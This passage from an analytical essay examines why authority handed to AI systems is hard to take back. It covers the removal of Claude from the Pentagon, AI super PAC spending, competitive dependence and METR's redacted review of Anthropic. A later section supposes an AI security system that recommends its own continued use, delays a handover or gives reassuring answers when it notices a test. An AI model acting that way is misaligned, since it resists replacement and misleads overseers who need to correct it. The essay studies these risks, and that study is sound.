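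Hegseth and OpenAI could each remove the model without the agreement of its users or anyone else, and both already had a substitute. The delay also helped them. OpenAI used its six months to make newer models more like GPT-4o, so fewer people had a reason to object the second time. Pentagon staff had less reason to want Claude back with each workflow they rebuilt for another model.

The resistance mostly fits Coate and Morris's model, in which people defend an arrangement more strongly when they have invested in it. At the Pentagon, people building workflows with Claude were among those stalling. Many of GPT-4o's defenders described the time they had spent learning how to work with it. The campaign to save GPT-4o only weakly contradicts Olson's expectation that scattered beneficiaries will stay silent, because a post or a signature takes almost no effort and far fewer people seem to have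 given up a subscription.

The same investment could make the next removal harder. Staff who have rebuilt their work around ChatGPT now have a reason to defend it. The IT specialists who objected in March had reasons beyond loyalty to Claude. One contractor said they hated the order because they "had finally gotten operators comfortable using AI". They could accept a different model, but would have had more reason to resist an order to stop using AI altogether.

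## What differs when the authority moves to AI systems

After Claude was removed from the Pentagon, analysts there worked with other AI models. Giving the work back to people would be a harder test of the cui bono objection, especially if those people could no longer check what the AI had been doing.

Imagine a national security agency whose AI systems read intercepted messages, choose which suspects to investigate and decide which officials may see secrets. A committee of legislators oversees the agency. The systems go through millions of files a day, far too many for the committee to check, and they also write the reports it receives. After some years, a few members propose that human officers should make the decisions again. Several features of AI could help or hinder each of the four steps from gain to entrenchment:

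| Step | What could make it more likely | What could make it less likely |
|---|---|---|
| Someone gains | One system does the work of thousands of officers | Vendors compete on price, which cuts each one's profit |
| They notice | Vendors know what each contract earns them | The agency's staff forget how they worked before |
| They organise | A few firms and investors hold much of the gain | Those firms are rivals and disagree about regulation |
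| Their resistance works | The overseers depend on the agency for evidence | Voters distrust AI, and governments can replace or ban a model |

### What the industry's election money bought

AI companies and their investors have organised politically. The first large AI super PAC, Leading the Future, launched in August 2025. A super PAC can spend unlimited sums on elections if it does not coordinate with candidates. Donors including OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave it $125 million, according to Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election*. It backs candidates who want one national set of AI rules instead of differing state laws, according to Fox News' *AI-backed super PAC expands into multiple GOP primaries after claiming early wins*.

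A rival network, Public First, wants stricter regulation. Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave the network $1 million. Anthropic gave millions to a nonprofit linked to the network, on condition that none of the money be spent on elections. Public First said it spent more than $63 million on the midterms, while Leading the Future spent at least $54 million, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*. People who profit from AI therefore funded both sides, and the side that wanted more regulation seems to have spent more.

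The two networks fought hardest over Alex Bores, who wrote New York's AI law and lost a Democratic primary for Congress in June. Leading the Future spent $8 million against him and Public First spent $15 million for him. Sledge's count from election records is slightly lower, at $21.3 million for the two together, or about two-fifths of what they spent on all primaries.

Leading the Future lost some of its support by winning that race. Brockman had already given $25 million and planned to give another $25 million, but he backed out after many OpenAI employees objected. The group's only named Democratic donor said he would not give again. By late October, only 5 per cent of the AI networks' direct spending had gone to contested races in the general election. Stan (2026) reports in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* that the largest share of this money went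 to supporting Darline Graham, a Republican running for the Senate in South Carolina. NDTV Profit puts the spending on her at more than $4.1 million, and Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, in *Dems made Big Tech a foil*, put it at $4.8 million. She lost in a state that Donald Trump had won by 18 points in 2024.

Leading the Future backed 48 congressional candidates, of whom 41 won, with two races undecided. Ten of Public First's 17 candidates won. These figures are a poor measure of influence, because many of Leading the Future's candidates had safe seats. Winners also don't always do what their donors hoped. Leading the Future spent over $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, the next governor of Florida, who then supported state AI rules that its funders opposed.

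The industry may not need to win many elections, though, if it only wants to block regulation. A spokesman for Leading the Future pointed out that AI regulation needs 60 votes in the Senate, so 41 senators can stop it. Galvin and Hacker found that the winners from policy drift have the same advantage.

Most of this money went to defending companies' freedom from rules, not authority that an AI system already exercises. UA.News' *AI-linked committees spent $4.8m backing losing Graham* describes the main dispute as whether a national law should override the states' own safeguards. Suppose a state requires AI developers to publish their safety tests. The developers may hate the law, but it does not return any decisions from a machine to an official. If their super PAC defeats it, that is evidence of organised lobbying, but only indirect evidence of what they would do if the security agency wanted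 to bring its officers back.

The indirect evidence still carries some weight. Starting a lobby is expensive, and this one now has donors, staff and a plan to spend again in 2028, so c has fallen in the earlier condition for when a beneficiary will act. The committee also could not count on Public First to take its side. NDTV Profit describes both networks as promoters of AI funded largely by people in technology, and a company can sincerely support safety rules and still want the government to keep buying its models.

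### Dependence without a defender

Even if every vendor stayed out of politics, the agency might be unable to give up its systems. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes how this could happen. Organisations that let AI guide their decisions outpace those that refuse, so the others have to follow. As AI speeds up the work, people need more AI to keep up. It first writes emails, then runs projects, and later manages whole departments and supply chains. People lose the skills to take over, and essential services come to depend on the systems, until switching them off would be like shutting down the power grid. Managers hand over their authority "not because anyone consciously aims to surrender" it, but because keeping it would put them at a disadvantage.

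The same pressure applies to armed forces. A government could not easily remove AI from its military while rival countries kept theirs, because that would put its own country in danger. Each step towards dependence saves time or money and looks sensible in the moment.

This argument holds even if no one defends the shift. In the earlier condition for reversal, V > S + D, competition with rivals makes S grow every year, even if D is zero. A country that reverses puts itself at a disadvantage to its rivals, even if they never lobby its legislature or know about the proposal.

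The problem is worse than the one regulators faced with Libor, as an example with invented scores shows. Two hostile countries both rely on AI for security. Compared with both keeping it, each gains 10 if both return to human officers, because each is less likely to lose control of its own systems. If only one returns, it loses 30 and the other gains 20. Each country does better by keeping its AI whatever the other chooses, so both keep it, although both would prefer that neither had it. Libor's users had every reason to leave once the rest had left, and regulators could set a date for them to do so. A country still gains by keeping its AI after its rival has given it up, and no regulator has authority over both countries.

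Hendrycks and his colleagues offer this as a scenario and do not measure how far it has gone. They also recommend that states adopt AI-enabled weapons and carefully integrate AI into military command, because strength increasingly depends on it. This is consistent with their warning, since they want people to keep meaningful control. But it shows how strong the pressure is, because even a government that accepted their whole warning would still have reason to give AI a larger military role.

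Competitive pressure also varies with the work. A welfare office has no foreign rival that will get ahead if its officers check people's income by hand. The security agency competes with other countries when it reads intercepted messages, but mostly not when it decides which of its own officials may see secrets. The committee could probably take back those clearance decisions first. If they stayed with the AI for years without pressure from rivals, switching costs or organised defence would be a better explanation than competition.

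*Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* reaches a similar conclusion by a different argument. In its model, governments keep moving experts from long-term work to the latest crisis, and eventually have too few left to challenge what AI systems decide. With no countermeasures, the simulation reaches the point of no return in 15 to 20 years. Adding formal ways for people to contest decisions and guaranteeing attention to the most important problems only delays it to between 25 and 35 years. These figures depend on the model's inputs and are not a forecast. More useful is the paper's practical suggestion to reserve some important decisions for people, even when this is slower, because people will lose the ability to decide if they never use it.

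### Evidence that only the overseen can supply

The committee has to persuade other legislators that a return to human officers is worth the trouble. Suppose, with invented figures, that the AI misses 30 serious threats a year and officers would miss 20. The committee hears about a missed threat only when it leads to an attack, which happens one time in ten. So it knows of only three of the AI's misses a year, and it has no figure for the officers because they no longer do the work. The officers may also have lost the skill to judge that work, as at the FAA. The agency can truthfully reply that nobody has shown that officers would do better. V may be large, but the committee cannot prove it, even if the agency hides nothing.

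A recent review of Anthropic shows that overseers can depend on those they examine, although here people at the company, rather than AI systems, held the evidence, and the reviewers had no authority over them. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, examined Anthropic's internal data from August to October 2026 to see whether AI was speeding up the company's research. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and that AI accounted for roughly 80 per cent of the acceleration. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) notes that METR considered the estimate very uncertain and gave a range of 1.3 to 3 times.

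Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information before publication. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that the company removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative for its conclusions. Anthropic said it was removing "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Sam McCandlish, one of its founders, accepted that this made METR's work harder to check. In a statement reprinted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he said the details were commercially sensitive and could also show others how to go faster, which would worsen the risks METR was worried about.

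This is a good reason for secrecy. An overseer can object to secrecy that only protects a company's reputation, but it is much harder to demand publication when publishing might do harm. The security agency would have an even better reason, because publishing its evidence would show enemies what it can detect. The usual answer is to let a few trusted inspectors see everything, but then everybody else has to trust the inspectors. METR acknowledged that the public must rely on its judgement more than is ideal.

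The inspectors also need access from the companies they inspect. Anthropic invited METR, which takes no payment for its work but receives access to models from the companies it evaluates, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. A company that can end this access has some leverage over the inspectors, even if it never threatens to do so.

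There is little sign that this made METR timid. In May, METR (2026) had judged that an earlier Anthropic report on the risks of AI automating research did not adequately support its conclusion. In November, it compared the public and private versions of the August report and said the public one understated the acceleration. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought they might already have crossed the company's threshold for an early warning. METR had kept the right to tell readers when redactions affected its findings. Heavy redaction is also avoidable. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot study of four AI companies, found no important redactions beyond those it noted in the text.

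METR could disagree with Anthropic because it saw data as well as opinions. In informal polls, some employees thought the newest model let them work up to 12 times faster. METR treated these answers as very weak evidence, partly because one person's speedup is not the same as the whole company's. The committee would also need data. It could have officers decide a random sample of clearance files without seeing the AI's answer, then compare how the officials in the sample and the rest behaved over the following years. The FAA got this kind of comparison when it and Boeing issued certificates in alternate weeks. The sample would cost money, but it would give the committee a figure for human performance and keep some officers in practice.

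### Whether an AI can be a beneficiary

The agency also differs from an ordinary bureaucracy because the recipient of the authority can give advice about who should have it. Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet (2026), in *The Digital Gorilla*, argue that the law should treat some AI systems as a fourth kind of actor in society, alongside people, the state and enterprises, because such systems already screen job applicants, decide on loans and make financial trades with little human involvement. They call the claim functional, meaning it does not depend on whether AI is conscious or has moral status.

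This helps trace where power has gone, but an actor in this sense does not necessarily benefit from having it. An AI system can decide who gets a loan without benefiting from the decision. The committee needs to know whether the system would behave in ways that keep it in charge.

An AI security system might advise people to keep using it because it has goals of its own that it pursues from one situation to the next. Whatever those goals are, it can usually achieve more of them while it remains in use, so it would have much the same reason as a vendor to resist being removed. Its advice might also favour its continued use without any such goal. Researchers have found that language models asked to judge work sometimes favour their own. A security system with this bias could rate its past decisions above the officers' and therefore recommend itself.

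The committee could try to tell whether a system wants to stay in use or merely likes its own kind of answer by asking it about a replacement that would make nearly identical decisions. If it merely likes its own kind of answer, it should rate the replacement about as highly as itself. A system that wants to stay in use should rate the replacement lower, and if the committee ignored its advice, it might try something else, such as delaying the handover. But it might also notice the test and give the reassuring answer, so a high rating would be weak evidence that it isn't trying to stay in use.

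Bias alone could stop a reversal. Suppose a return to human officers is worth $230 million, switching costs $220 million and nobody objects. The committee should go ahead. But if it relies on the system's estimate of the benefit, and that estimate is 5 per cent too low, the benefit will appear to be $218.5 million, less than the cost, and the committee will drop the idea. The reversal then fails without two of the four steps, since nobody has noticed a gain or organised to protect it.

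This sort of bias is also easier to deal with than a lobby. The committee can ask a competing vendor's model, or its own economists, to make the estimate. Developers could also train a system to lean towards human control, and then its advice would help the reformers.

A system with aims would be a more serious opponent, and Olson's theory might not apply to it. If thousands of copies of one model all pursued the same goal, no copy would have a reason to leave the work to the others, because its own effort would serve that goal. This is speculation, and such systems may never exist. If they did, the copies would still need some way to influence the committee, such as the reports they write.

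### Replacing vendors, angry voters and a ban in June

Some features of AI make reversal easier. The Pentagon could change vendors in about seven months because other companies had similar models ready. As long as several companies sell models good enough for the job, none of them can dictate terms to the agency for long. This competition would help the committee less if it wanted to stop using AI, because there would be no contract for a competitor to win. All the vendors would lose business, and they are few enough that, by Olson's argument, they would campaign together against the change.

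They would face an unfriendly public. In the NBC exit poll in November 2026, two-thirds of voters said AI would do society more harm than good. Forty-three cities voted to restrict data centres. Manny Rutinel of Colorado and Scott Wiener of California, who wrote two of the most sweeping state AI laws, won seats in Congress. Miller and colleagues report that Democrats who campaigned against data centres beat Republican incumbents in Texas and Ohio. As Galvin and Hacker would expect, people who thought they were losing from a change organised against it, and at least some politicians now have more to fear from those voters than from the industry's money.

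Those voters could see a data centre or a lost job. Someone the security agency wrongly refused a clearance might never learn that an AI had made the decision, let alone find the others it had refused. Public anger about AI in general could still help the committee, but only if somebody connected that anger to the agency.

Governments can also act very quickly. On 12 June 2026 the US government imposed export controls on Anthropic's two most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, to stop foreign nationals from using them. The company took both offline the same day. Broadband Breakfast's *Anthropic Said Friday it Took Its Latest AI Models Offline* (2026) carried a report calling this the government's most significant step yet to restrict access to advanced AI. The Indian Express' *Anthropic set to restore Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) describes it as the first major use of export law against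 AI models rather than chips or other hardware.

Two weeks later, officials let Anthropic offer Mythos 5 to a limited group of trusted American organisations. On 30 June they withdrew all the controls, and the company began restoring access the next day. In return, Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks in the models, work with the government on standards and releases for these and future models, and report malicious activity, according to the commerce secretary's letter, reported in Hindustan Times' *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models, restoration begins tomorrow*. OpenAI, after its own discussions with the government, limited its next model, GPT-5.6, to vetted partners at first. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, supported safety testing but disliked "the idea of the government picking the customers".

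A wealthy company with strong reasons to keep selling its best products stopped within a day, and the government gained more say over future releases. This counts against the idea that AI companies are already too powerful to control. It is weaker evidence about authority that an institution has come to depend on. Anthropic had released Fable widely only that week and had kept Mythos to a small group, so hardly anyone could have rebuilt their work around either model. Switching away from them therefore took almost no effort, unlike at the Pentagon.

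A government could ban its own security agency's AI in a day, but it would have to live with the consequences until enough officers had relearned the work. Before signing the order, it would probably ask the agency how dangerous that period would be, and the AI would write the agency's answer.
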